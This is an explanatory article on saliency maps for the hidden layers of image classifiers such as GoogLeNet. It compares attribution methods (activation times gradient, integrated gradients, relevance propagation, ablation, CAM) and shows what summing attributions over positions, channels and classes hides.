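# Saliency maps for the hidden layers of image classifiers: what summing over positions, channels and classes shows and hides

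## What is a hidden layer, and why take a saliency map of one?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever" or "soup bowl". Since about 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks. Between the pixels and the answer, a network computes many intermediate numbers, and training on labelled photographs sets the rules for computing them. A saliency map is a heatmap that marks which parts of a picture contributed most to the network's answer. The earliest maps for these networks scored pixels. Later ones score the intermediate numbers, which are more useful for explanation because many of them correspond to recognisable things like fur or ears. But one picture produces hundreds of thousands of these numbers, so anyone making a map has to choose how to summarise them.

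### From pixels to class scores

Much of the research on these intermediate numbers uses GoogLeNet, a network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 150,528 numbers in all. The first layer runs 64 detectors over the picture, each a small grid of weights. The network lays a grid over a patch of the picture, multiplies each number in the patch by the matching weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. A large total means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then slides the grid across the picture and repeats the calculation at each position with the same weights. This operation is called a convolution, and it gives convolutional networks their name.

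The second layer runs its own detectors over the outputs of the first, and the third over the outputs of the second, so each detects combinations of the patterns found by the layer before it. GoogLeNet has 22 layers with trained weights. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), the source of much of the thinking behind hidden-layer maps, shows that GoogLeNet's early layers detect edges and its later ones detect more elaborate shapes and parts of objects.

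Every stage between the pixels and the final answer is a hidden layer. Its output is a block of numbers with three axes. Two run across and down the picture, and the third runs through the list of detectors. At the layer that Szegedy's team labelled 4d, a little past the middle of the network, the block measures 14 by 14 by 528. One cell of the 14-by-14 grid is a *position*. One of the 528 detectors, applied at every position, is a *channel*. One channel at one position is a *unit*, and its output for a given picture is its *activation*. Layer 4d therefore has 103,488 units. Deeper layers have coarser grids and more channels, from 28 by 28 positions and 256 channels at layer 3a to 7 by 7 positions and 1,024 channels at the last hidden layer with a grid.

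After that last grid, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions, and a final layer turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 *class scores*, or logits, one for each class. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. Attribution methods mostly work with the raw score. One reason to prefer it, given in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), is that the easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to make the other classes unlikely, which need not involve any evidence for that class. The paper makes this point about generating images, but it also applies to explaining how a network classifies them.

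The other quantity we need is the *gradient*, the rate at which a class score changes when one number inside the network increases slightly and the other numbers at the same stage stay fixed. If a unit's gradient for "Labrador retriever" is 0.5, raising its activation by 0.01 raises the Labrador score by about 0.005. A single backward pass, the same procedure that training uses, gives the gradient for every unit in a layer.

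The *receptive field* of a unit is the region of the picture that can affect its activation. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a formula for its width. The width starts at one pixel, and each layer adds one less than its detector's width, multiplied by the spacing, in pixels, of the cells the detector reads. GoogLeNet's first detectors are 7 pixels wide, so they add 6 and the receptive field is 7. By layer 4d, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, so a detector five cells wide adds 64 pixels. The receptive field at layer 4d is 363 pixels a side, which is wider than the picture.

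So a unit at the centre of the grid can respond to any pixel in the image. In practice, pixels near the middle of its receptive field affect it most, because more paths connect them to the unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off in a bell shape and that the effective receptive field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Heatmaps can therefore reasonably show a position's score over the patch of the image at the centre of its receptive field. But the edges of that patch are a drawing convention, and pixels outside them can also affect the score.

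### Maps of pixels

The ordinary saliency map dates from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with an imaginary classifier whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so that the size of each weight measures how important its pixel is. A real network behaves approximately this way only for very small changes to one particular picture, and the gradients of the class score with respect to the pixels then serve as the weights. Their map takes the absolute value of each gradient and, since a pixel has three colour values, keeps the largest of the three. Computing the map takes one backward pass and no information about where the object is. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, the error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system did learn from marked locations. They credited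 Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, still teaches the method as one of the two basic tools for seeing which part of a picture a prediction depends on.

Olah and colleagues had two complaints about maps of this sort, one of them about the pixel itself. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it and changes when somebody brightens the photograph or turns up the contrast, though the photograph still shows the same dog. A pixel is also very far from a concept like "Labrador". Bau (2024) observes in *Salience Maps* that such maps are often speckled, with dark pixels between bright ones. It is hard to believe that the dark pixels are unimportant when they probably belong to the same shape that the network detected.

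Their other complaint is about using the map. It shows the scores for one class at a time, and a reader can't investigate a bright spot any further. The map doesn't show whether the texture or the outline made the spot bright, or whether the same spot would also have counted towards another breed.

### Scoring what the network detected

Olah and colleagues proposed making saliency maps of the hidden layers instead of the pixels. A pixel map can show at most whether the colour of some pixel mattered for "Labrador retriever", while a hidden-layer map can show whether the floppy ear that the network detected at some position mattered. An *attribution* is a number for how much a unit, or a group of units, contributed to a class score. Olah and colleagues estimated it with a simple linear approximation and expected better methods to replace theirs. They also computed attributions from each position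 to all 1,000 classes, so that a reader could hover over a position and see which classes it supported most.

An experiment in Birchfield's textbook, which an AI model largely wrote, compares a pixel map with a map of a hidden layer. It trained a network to tell cats from cars, with a white square five pixels wide added to one corner of every car picture in the training set. The network learned to rely on the square, classifying 98% of test pictures correctly when the cars had it and 63% when they did not. On pictures without the square, the brightest point of the pixel map still fell in that corner 56% of the time, compared with 92% for a map of the last convolutional layer made with a method called Grad-CAM. The difference doesn't seem to arise just because a coarser map has fewer places for its peak to fall, since for a network trained without the square, neither kind of map peaked in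 that corner on any picture that had the square. The experiment is weak evidence in favour of using the hidden layer, because it covers only one toy network with one planted flaw.

Saliency maps of hidden layers are hard to interpret because the channels have no labels. People know what a pixel is and what "Labrador retriever" means, but not what channel 143 of some middle layer detects. Learning that this channel contributed strongly is useful only if someone can find out what it detects.

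### Pictures for channels

The 2018 article's solution is the *semantic dictionary*, which pairs each channel with a synthetic picture that strongly excites it. *Feature Visualization* explains how to make such a picture. The process starts with random noise, computes the gradient of the channel's activation with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network happens to respond strongly. Researchers therefore penalise fine-grained noise, for instance, or randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image between steps, so that only patterns that excite the channel despite these changes can build up.

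These pictures turn the activations at one position into a row of small images sorted by activation strength, such as a drooping ear, a snout and a patch of fur. Olah and colleagues preferred images to words because words lose too much detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels, which seem to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it, and a single label would hide these differences. They preferred synthetic images to photographs because a photograph also contains things that tend to accompany the pattern a channel detects. A channel that detects fur will respond to photographs of dogs, and a reader may wrongly conclude that it detects dogs.

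The dictionary relies on each channel having one fairly consistent meaning, but many channels don't have one. *Feature Visualization* shows a channel in layer 4e that responds to cat faces, foxes and car bodies. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two possible reasons for such mixtures. The network may encode a concept as a combination of channels, so that no single channel matches it, or it may represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has channels. Olah and colleagues knew of the problem and chose GoogLeNet for their demonstrations because its units seemed unusually meaningful.

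Synthetic pictures help people predict what excites a channel, but ordinary photographs help more. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet itself. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then picked which of two new photographs excited it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with ordinary photographs that excite the channel, which were included only as a baseline. Guessing would give 50%. When participants saw just one reference image, the figures dropped to 65% and 73%. These lower figures are more relevant to a semantic dictionary, which typically shows one small picture per channel.

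Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs worked better than synthetic images in every network where they compared the two, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Scores fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme photographs for the question. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), Geirhos and colleagues found in 2023 that convolutional networks process synthetic images differently from natural ones. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, report that existing methods for making synthetic images often produce unrecognisable ones, and they try to fix this by bringing the images' statistics closer to those of real photographs.

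The dictionary is still usable despite these problems. Olah and colleagues allowed for other kinds of picture, and a careful user would probably put real photographs next to the synthetic ones. But the label on a channel is a guess of moderate quality, so any explanation that relies on "the floppy-ear detector" is uncertain too.

### Positions, channels and classes

Even when the channels are interpretable, a hidden layer has far too many attributions for a person to read. At layer 4d, each of the 103,488 units has an attribution to each of the 1,000 classes, which makes more than 103 million numbers for one photograph. The designer of a display has to decide which positions, channels and classes to combine or leave out, and every choice that shortens the list loses information.

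The designer can keep the positions and add up the channels at each one. For one class, this gives 196 numbers, few enough to draw as a heatmap. The heatmap shows where in the picture the contributions lie, but it combines the ear and the fur that the network detected at the same position into a single number. The designer can instead add up each channel over all positions, which gives 528 numbers to rank, perhaps with the floppy-ear channel near the top. The ranking shows which channels counted but not where, so an ear on the dog and an ear-like fold in the blanket behind it go into the same total. Olah and colleagues described both kinds of sum as "extremely lossy". They still found the ranking too long, because a person would need hours to work through the many channels that each affect the score slightly.

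The choice of class is easier to miss, because researchers usually present a saliency map for one class without mentioning the others. A map for "Labrador retriever" leaves out the attributions for the other 999 classes. Some of those may be nearly identical to the Labrador's. For example, a position that raises the Labrador score may raise the golden retriever score just as much, so it doesn't help explain why the network predicted one breed over the other.

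## How is one unit's contribution to a class calculated?

The *attribution table* for a class has a row for each position in one hidden layer and a column for each channel, and each cell contains one unit's attribution to that class. The heatmap shows the row sums, and the channel ranking orders the channels by their column sums.

Most methods for filling in such a table were designed for pixels. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) describes a simple way to apply them to a hidden layer by splitting the network at that layer, treating the lower part as fixed preprocessing, and treating the activations as the input to the upper part. In the formulas below, *a* is a unit's activation, *S* is the class score and ∂S/∂a is the gradient.

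The four methods below agree if the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, but they can disagree if the effect of one unit depends on the other units' activations.

### Activation times gradient

The cheapest method multiplies two numbers that are already at hand:

attribution = a × ∂S/∂a

The displays in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* use this linear approximation, which multiplies the gradient by the activation. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that shows why the gradient alone doesn't measure contribution. Suppose that 100,000 dollars in one investment grow by a factor of 1.05 and 1,000 dollars in another grow by a factor of 10. The second has the larger gradient, so it is the better place for the next dollar. But the first accounts for 105,000 of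 the final 115,000 dollars and the second for 10,000. Multiplying each gradient by the activation, which here is the amount invested, gives these contributions.

One forward pass and one backward pass fill in the whole table for one class. A second class needs another backward pass, though only through the upper part of the network.

The method is exact when the class score is a weighted sum of the units' activations. In GoogLeNet this is true at the last hidden layer with a grid, since only the averaging and the final weights come after it. If a channel has weight *w* for a class, each of its 49 units contributes *a* × *w* / 49, where *a* is the unit's activation. The contributions of all units, plus a constant for the class, add up to the class score.

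In earlier layers, activation times gradient can go wrong because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and the product extends that effect to the whole activation. One problem is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a score that rises from 0 to 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient and therefore the attribution are zero, although the score would drop from 1 to 0 without the unit. The product can also overshoot, as *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes. If a score stays at zero until the activation reaches 1 and then rises at the same rate as the activation, an activation of 1.1 gives a score of only 0.1 but a product of 1.1.

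### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to look at the gradient along the way instead of only at the end. They choose a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black picture. They then move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and average the gradient over the journey. With a′ for a unit's baseline activation, the formula at a hidden layer is:

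attribution = (a − a′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂a dt, with the gradient taken at a′ + t(a − a′) for all units at once

In the saturation example, as the activation rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the range and 0 for the second. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score. In the overshoot example, the same calculation gives 0.1, which also equals the change in the score.

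These results follow from a property called *completeness*, which means that the attributions of all units in the layer add up to the difference between the score for the real input and the score for the baseline. In each tiny step from the baseline to the real input, the score changes by the sum, over all units, of each unit's gradient times its change. Adding up these products over all the steps gives both the total change in the score and the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal.

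Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic but a weak requirement, because a method that credited the whole difference to one arbitrary unit would also satisfy it.

At a hidden layer there is a choice of journeys. One can scale the activations themselves up from zero in a straight line. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead fade in the photograph from black and follow what each hidden unit does in the meantime. They call the resulting attribution *conductance*. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance is the same thing as integrated gradients along the curved route that the activations take while the picture fades in. This gives a formula that is easy to program:

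attribution = the sum, over all steps, of the gradient at that step × the change in activation since the previous step

Conductance is complete at every hidden layer, meaning that the conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the score for the photograph minus the score for the black picture.

Both versions need many backward passes instead of one. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5% of the correct total, and they advise adding steps if the error is larger. Shrikumar and colleagues timed conductance at 564 seconds with 10 steps, compared with 14 seconds for a single gradient multiplied by the difference from the baseline. They thought better batching would narrow the gap.

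It isn't clear that conductance's extra computation helps much. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed channels from GoogLeNet one at a time, on 100 photographs, and compared the drop in the class score with several attribution methods. The drop had a correlation of 0.92 with activation times gradient and 0.79 with conductance. They warned that removing one channel at a time is so similar to taking a gradient that the test favours activation times gradient. In another test, they used each method to pick five channels and trained a small classifier on those channels alone. Over four sets of classes, the classifier was right 69% of the time with the channels conductance picked and 57% with those activation times gradient picked. With 20 channels, the figures were 88% and 84%.

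Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of the units at once from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In the second layer, conductance's estimate of the resulting change in the score was off by 255.5 on average, and the estimate from multiplying a single gradient by the difference from the baseline was off by 255.3. They cautioned that, because of saturation, the two methods may not be this close elsewhere.

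### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the class score and hand it back down through the network, one layer at a time. The share that a unit holds is its *relevance*. A unit *k* divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to what each one fed into it:

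relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here wᵢₖ is the weight on the connection from *i* to *k*, and the sum in the denominator runs over everything that feeds into *k*. Suppose three units feed 4, 3 and −1 into a unit with a relevance of 12. The inputs add up to 6, so the three units receive 8, 6 and −2 of that relevance. A unit's own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. To fill in the attribution table for a hidden layer, one stops at that layer instead of continuing to the pixels. In practice, programmers add a small number to the denominator so that it never comes too close to zero.

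Relevance propagation takes about as much computation as activation times gradient, and in many networks it gives the same answer. Ancona and colleagues proved this for networks whose only nonlinear step is to replace negative totals with zero, an operation called a ReLU. The proof assumes that any constant a unit adds to its total also receives its share of the relevance. A ReLU that is on passes its total through unchanged, so the division by the total cancels out, leaving the activation times the weights on the way up, which is activation times gradient. A ReLU that is off has no relevance to pass down, and its gradient is zero too. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) extends the result to max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest number in a small window. From layer 3a upwards, GoogLeNet consists of such parts, so for the layers people usually map, the basic rule gives the same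 table as activation times gradient.

If the network also adds no constants, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give the same result as the other methods. This is because doubling all the activations in a layer then doubles the class score, and the gradient is the same everywhere on the straight line from zero to the actual activations. Real networks, including GoogLeNet, do add constants, so the results match only roughly at best.

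The basic rule is only one option. Bach and colleagues defined their method as a set of constraints, mainly that total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer, and acknowledged that many rules satisfy them. One of their examples keeps the total the same but is useless, because it makes every input count in favour of whatever the classifier decided. Later rules favour positive contributions or differ from layer to layer. Rao and colleagues found that relevance propagation could beat every other method at locating objects, but only with a careful choice of rules for each network. The rules also take work to program. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) points out that each new kind of network module needs its own rule and that the number of kinds is unlimited, so it proposes rules for elementary operations instead.

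### Removing the unit

The most direct method sets a unit to zero, runs the upper part of the network again and records how far the class score falls:

attribution = S(all units) − S(the same units, with this one set to zero)

Removing a single unit and rerunning the network gives that unit's contribution exactly, by definition, in any network. But every unit needs a separate run, so layer 4d would need 103,488. Bau counts needing hundreds of runs as a drawback when people cover parts of a photograph with a grey square. However, each run gives the change in all 1,000 class scores, whereas gradient methods need a backward pass for each class. Removing whole channels takes only 528 runs, and removing whole positions takes 196.

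Zero is also a choice of baseline. A channel that is usually active may be further from normal at zero than at its average value, and the upper layers may never have received such a combination of activations in training.

The more serious problem is that the effects of removing units one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose two units are on, and either alone can raise a score to its maximum of 1. Removing just one leaves the score at 1, so each unit gets an attribution of zero, yet removing both lowers the score to 0. Integrated gradients assigns each unit one half.

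To test how often this matters, Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of pixels (or words, for networks that read text) and checked how well the sum of the attributions predicted the change in the score. Attributions found by removing one pixel at a time gave the best predictions for small sets, but their predictions got steadily worse as the sets grew. For larger sets they recommended integrated gradients or relevance propagation. They also proved that none of the methods can be right for sets of every size unless the network behaves linearly on the task, because one number per unit can't represent the effects of combinations.

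### A score on which the methods disagree

Suppose a score is the product of two activations, s = x × y. If x = 2 and y = 3, the score is 6, and setting either activation to 0 would reduce it to 0.

Consider a class score that is the product of two units, x = 2 and y = 3, so the score is 6. The gradient with respect to x is y, or 3, so activation times gradient gives x an attribution of 2 × 3 = 6. The same calculation for y gives 3 × 2 = 6. Removing either unit lowers the score from 6 to 0, so removal also gives each unit an attribution of 6. With both methods, the attributions add up to 12, twice the score.

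Integrated gradients increase both activations in proportion from zero, so halfway along, x is 1 and y is 1.5. The gradient for x grows evenly from 0 to 3, so its average is 1.5, and multiplying by x = 2 gives a contribution of 3. The gradient for y averages 1, and multiplying by y = 3 also gives 3.

When the units are switched on one at a time, the credit each receives depends on the order. If x rises from 0 to 2 first, y is still zero, so the score stays at zero and x receives no credit. When y then rises from 0 to 3, the score rises from 0 to 6 and y receives all the credit. If y is switched on first, x receives all 6.

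| Method | x | y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Removing one unit | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, straight line from zero | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Switching on x, then y | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Switching on y, then x | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The last three rows are all complete and use the same baseline. They differ only in the path, which is what *path dependence* means. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, in general, the start and end of the path fix the total but not how it is divided among the features.

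Relevance propagation requires choosing a rule instead of a path. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a recent rule that gives each factor of a product half the relevance, so x and y get 3 each. An older rule treats one factor as a constant and gives all the relevance to the other. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that with three factors, the equal split depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. Both networks compute the same function, and removal gives every factor 24 in both.

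GoogLeNet never multiplies two activations, so the product is a simplified stand-in for its computation. But ReLUs can compute the smaller of two numbers, and the same problem arises there. Sundararajan and colleagues note that with activations of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give the whole score of 1 to the first unit, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line. Averaging over the two orders in which the units can be switched on gives each unit one half. They called preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

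Researchers have tried to settle the matter with axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, and that path methods are the only ones that meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the second claim false. It relied on a theorem about sharing a project's costs, which assumes that more demand never lowers the cost, but in a neural network a higher activation can lower the score. Adding one more condition makes the claim true. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, offered several lists of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy. Researchers still consider other paths, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to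 Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that changing the path sacrifices at most the equal treatment of interchangeable inputs. A user can learn from the axioms which properties each choice has, but not whether x "really" contributed 3 to the product, since no experiment on the network would distinguish a split of 3 and 3 from one of 0 and 6.

### Does path dependence matter near the output?

In 2018, Olah and colleagues replied to this objection that path dependence is no concern between adjacent layers, where the mapping is "essentially linear". For layers further apart, they wrote that in their experience attribution to the output was much more consistent from high-level features than from the input. They concluded that path dependence doesn't dominate.

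The first half of the reply is nearly right. Before the ReLU, a unit's total is a weighted sum of the activations below it, so the gradient is the same everywhere and every path gives the same attributions. The ReLU can bring path dependence back. Suppose a unit adds x = 2 and y = 3, subtracts a constant of 2 and replaces a negative result with zero. Its output is 3. If x is switched on first, x is credited with 0 and y with 3. If y is switched on first, x is credited with 2 and y with 1. Attributing the total before the ReLU avoids this. The word "adjacent" also needs care, because a labelled layer of GoogLeNet such as 4e is a small module. Most of its detectors take their input from other detectors in the module, and each detector is followed by a ReLU, so going from 4d to 4e usually means passing through two ReLUs.

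For the rest of the way to the output, the article reports experience but no measurements. The reply is provably correct at the last hidden layer with a grid, because the score is a weighted sum there. For earlier layers, the evidence is indirect. The correlation of 0.92 between activation times gradient and removal suggests that GoogLeNet's response to losing a single channel is close to linear. But all the other channels stayed on in that test, and path dependence concerns what happens when they are off. Rao and colleagues found that differences between some methods nearly disappear when the methods are applied at the same layer, which also fits the reply. However, they scored the methods by how much positive attribution fell on the correct picture in a grid of four, so two methods could score equally well and still divide the credit differently among the channels at each position.

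So path dependence is probably small just below the last layer, but nobody in this literature seems to have measured it at layer 4d, the layer in the article's opening display. Filling in the table along two or three different paths would be enough to measure it, and Olah and colleagues suggested that an interface could show how path-dependent its attributions are. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the network only if the methods share a baseline, a path and the other assumptions. By that standard, a disagreement between paths measures how much the table depends on the analyst's choice of path.

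### From one hidden layer to another

The target can be any number that the network computes from the layer in question, not just a class score. Replacing *S* in the formulas with the activation of a unit in a later layer gives an attribution from one hidden layer to another. This can show, for example, which channels of layer 4d contributed to a dog-head channel in layer 4e.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes interactive displays in which hovering over a position in one layer shows saliency maps on the other layers. Clicking on a channel shows the channels in lower layers that contributed most to it and the channels in higher layers that it supports most. For example, a reader can go from a channel for floppy ears to one for dog heads, and from there to the class "Labrador retriever".

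These displays need summaries even more than displays for classes do. Layer 4e has 14 by 14 positions and 832 channels, or 163,072 units, and pairing each of them with each unit of 4d gives nearly 17 billion pairs. Each unit in 4e depends on only a few neighbouring positions of 4d, so most pairs have an attribution of zero, but the rest are still too many to read. The target also has to be a single number, so anyone who wants the attribution to a whole channel must first choose how to combine its 196 activations, for instance by adding them.

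If a unit in 4d has a strong link to a unit in 4e, and that unit has a strong link to the class, the first unit didn't necessarily help the class through the second. The first unit may have helped through one channel and hurt through another. Conductance can address this for pixels. Dhamdhere and colleagues split a unit's conductance into one part per pixel, and each part measures how much of that pixel's attribution flows through the unit. Lundstrom and colleagues have a faster way to find the units responsible for one region of a pixel map.

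### Noise from max-pooling

GoogLeNet shrinks its grids by max-pooling. It moves a window three cells wide across each channel, two cells at a time, and keeps the largest activation at each stop. Olah and colleagues found that this filled their maps with noise and checkerboard patterns, so they made two corrections.

The noise arises because the unit with the largest activation in each window gets the entire gradient. If a window holds activations of 5, 4.9 and 0.1, the first unit gets all of it and the other two get none. A slight change to the photograph can make the second activation the largest and move the whole attribution to a neighbouring position. The first correction divides the gradient in proportion to the activations, so the three units get 50%, 49% and 1%. The checkerboard arises because the windows overlap. Away from the edges, a cell belongs to one, two or four windows depending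 on its position, so some cells can receive gradient through more windows than their neighbours. The second correction cancels out this pattern.

They applied both corrections only to maps of positions. Max-pooling works on each channel separately, so most of the noise moves credit between positions in the same channel. Summing each channel over all positions should therefore remove much of the noise.

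The corrected maps are easier to read, but their numbers are no longer gradients of the network. In the real network, raising the activation of 4.9 by 0.05 has no effect on that window's output, although the corrected gradient implies that it would. The true gradient is misleading too, because removing the largest activation lowers the output by only 0.1, as the second largest replaces it. Sharing the credit between two nearly equal units is a sensible compromise, but some of the map's smoothness then comes from the correction itself.

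### What sums can't recover

Tables with two positions and two channels are enough to show how the sums lose information, even when every attribution is right. The rows are a dog's head and back, and the columns are a floppy-ear channel and a fur channel.

| Table A | Ear | Fur | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Back | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Column sum | 5 | 5 | 10 |

| Table B | Ear | Fur | Row sum |
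|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Back | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Column sum | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In table A, the network correctly detected an ear on the head and fur on the back. In table B, the ear channel responded to the dog's back, which suggests that the network falsely detected an ear there. Both tables give the same heatmap, with 5 at each position, and the same channel ranking, with 5 for each channel, so a reader who has both summaries can't tell the tables apart. A table with 2.5 in every cell would also produce the same sums.

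Negative attributions make matters worse:

| Table C | Ear | Fur | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Back | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Column sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the score here is a weighted sum of these units, removing the ear unit at the head lowers it by 3, and removing the ear unit at the back raises it by 3. Every unit affects the score, but the positive and negative contributions add up to zero at each position and in each channel. This leaves the heatmap blank and both channel totals at zero, which makes the layer seem to have played no part in the decision. This loss of information is called *cancellation*.

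The combination of attributions in table C can't occur at GoogLeNet's last hidden layer that has a grid of positions. Activations there are never negative, and each channel has one weight per class, shared by all positions, so a channel's attributions to a class can't be positive at one position and negative at another. Different channels can still cancel each other at the same position. In earlier layers, a channel's gradient can change sign between positions, so the combination in table C is possible.

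Adding table C to any other two-by-two table changes every cell but none of the row or column sums. Larger tables have many more such patterns. At layer 4d, there are 196 row sums and 528 column sums, but only 723 of these 724 numbers are independent, because the rows and the columns must add up to the same total. Someone who knew all these sums could still choose 102,765 of the table's 103,488 cells freely and fill in the rest to match.

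## What does a map over positions show, and what does it hide?

Adding up the attributions of all the channels at one position gives the *spatial attribution* of that position to the class. In the attribution table, these totals are the row sums. With activation times gradient, the formula is:

spatial attribution of p = Σₖ aₖ(p) × ∂S/∂aₖ(p)

Here *p* is a position and the sum runs over the channels *k*. The total is positive if what the network detected at *p* raised the class score on balance, and negative if it lowered the score. If the attributions in the table are complete, the map is complete too, because its cells have the same sum as the table.

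### Class activation mapping

The map is exact if the network does nothing after the layer except average each channel and take a weighted sum. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) built *class activation mapping*, or CAM, on this fact in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Let fₖ(p) be the activation of channel *k* at position *p*, and wₖ the channel's weight for the class. The network adds up each channel over the positions and then combines the channels:

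S = Σₖ wₖ × Σₚ fₖ(p)

The order of the additions makes no difference, so one can combine the channels first:

S = Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖ × fₖ(p)

M(p) is the class activation map. A real network averages instead of adding, which only divides every cell by the number of positions. Zhou and colleagues left out the constant for each class because it hardly affected accuracy.

Suppose the Labrador class has a weight of 2 for an ear channel and 1 for a fur channel. The ear and fur activations are 3 and 1 at the dog's head, and 0 and 4 at its back. Summing the weighted activations over channels gives a map with 7 at the head and 4 at the back. Summing them over positions instead gives 6 for ears and 5 for fur. Both pairs add up to the class score of 11. These sums cover only the last step, from activations to score, and don't show how the network computed the activations from the pixels.

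Many networks of the time had several more layers between the last grid and the class scores, so Zhou's team had to rebuild and retrain them. In GoogLeNet, the team cut off every layer after 4e and added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, to get a grid of 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7. The rebuilt network's first guess was wrong on 35.0% of pictures, up from 31.9%, but its maps located objects better. The team drew a box around the largest connected region where the map exceeded a fifth of its maximum. With five guesses per picture, the error rate for both naming and boxing the object fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. Boxes based on GoogLeNet's pixel gradients had an error rate of 50.6%.

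Bounding boxes are a rough test of such a map, because the network may use only part of an object. The map for "barbell" highlights the plates, and the one for "briard", a breed of sheepdog, highlights the dog's head.

### Maps over earlier layers

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies the same sum to layers where it is only an approximation. Each position has attributions to all 1,000 classes, which are too many to draw, so the article's GoogLeNet display uses an algorithm designed to reduce each position's list to a few numbers while keeping similar lists similar. Positions that support similar classes then look alike, and one picture can show evidence for several classes at once.

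Zhou and colleagues stretched the CAM map over the photograph, while Olah and colleagues laid theirs over a grid of synthetic pictures, one per position. Each picture shows what all the channels at that position detected together, and cells with stronger activations are larger. Olah and colleagues objected that CAM goes straight back to the photograph instead of using what the hidden layer detected to explain the decision.

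The synthetic pictures help, but they show activations instead of attributions. If an ear channel and a fur channel are both strongly active at a position, the picture there mixes ear and fur, even if only the fur channel affected the class score. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the network detects many concepts at one position and that this display makes them hard to separate.

### One region, different detectors

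In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use a network that estimates people's ages to illustrate what a map loses by merging the channels. The network put three faces in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three heatmaps mark the region around the eyes. From the heatmaps alone, a reader might conclude that the same thing decided all three cases.

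When the researchers separated the contributions by channel, they found different features in each face. The network put the first face in the youngest group because of its large irises and round eyes. For the second, it relied on more visible whites of the eyes and more prominent eyebrows, and for the third, on heavy wrinkles around the eyes, pronounced tear sacs and a large, knobby nose. These heatmaps score pixels, but a hidden-layer map has the same problem because it also adds up all the channels. The feature descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of example photographs, so they are as uncertain as other channel labels.

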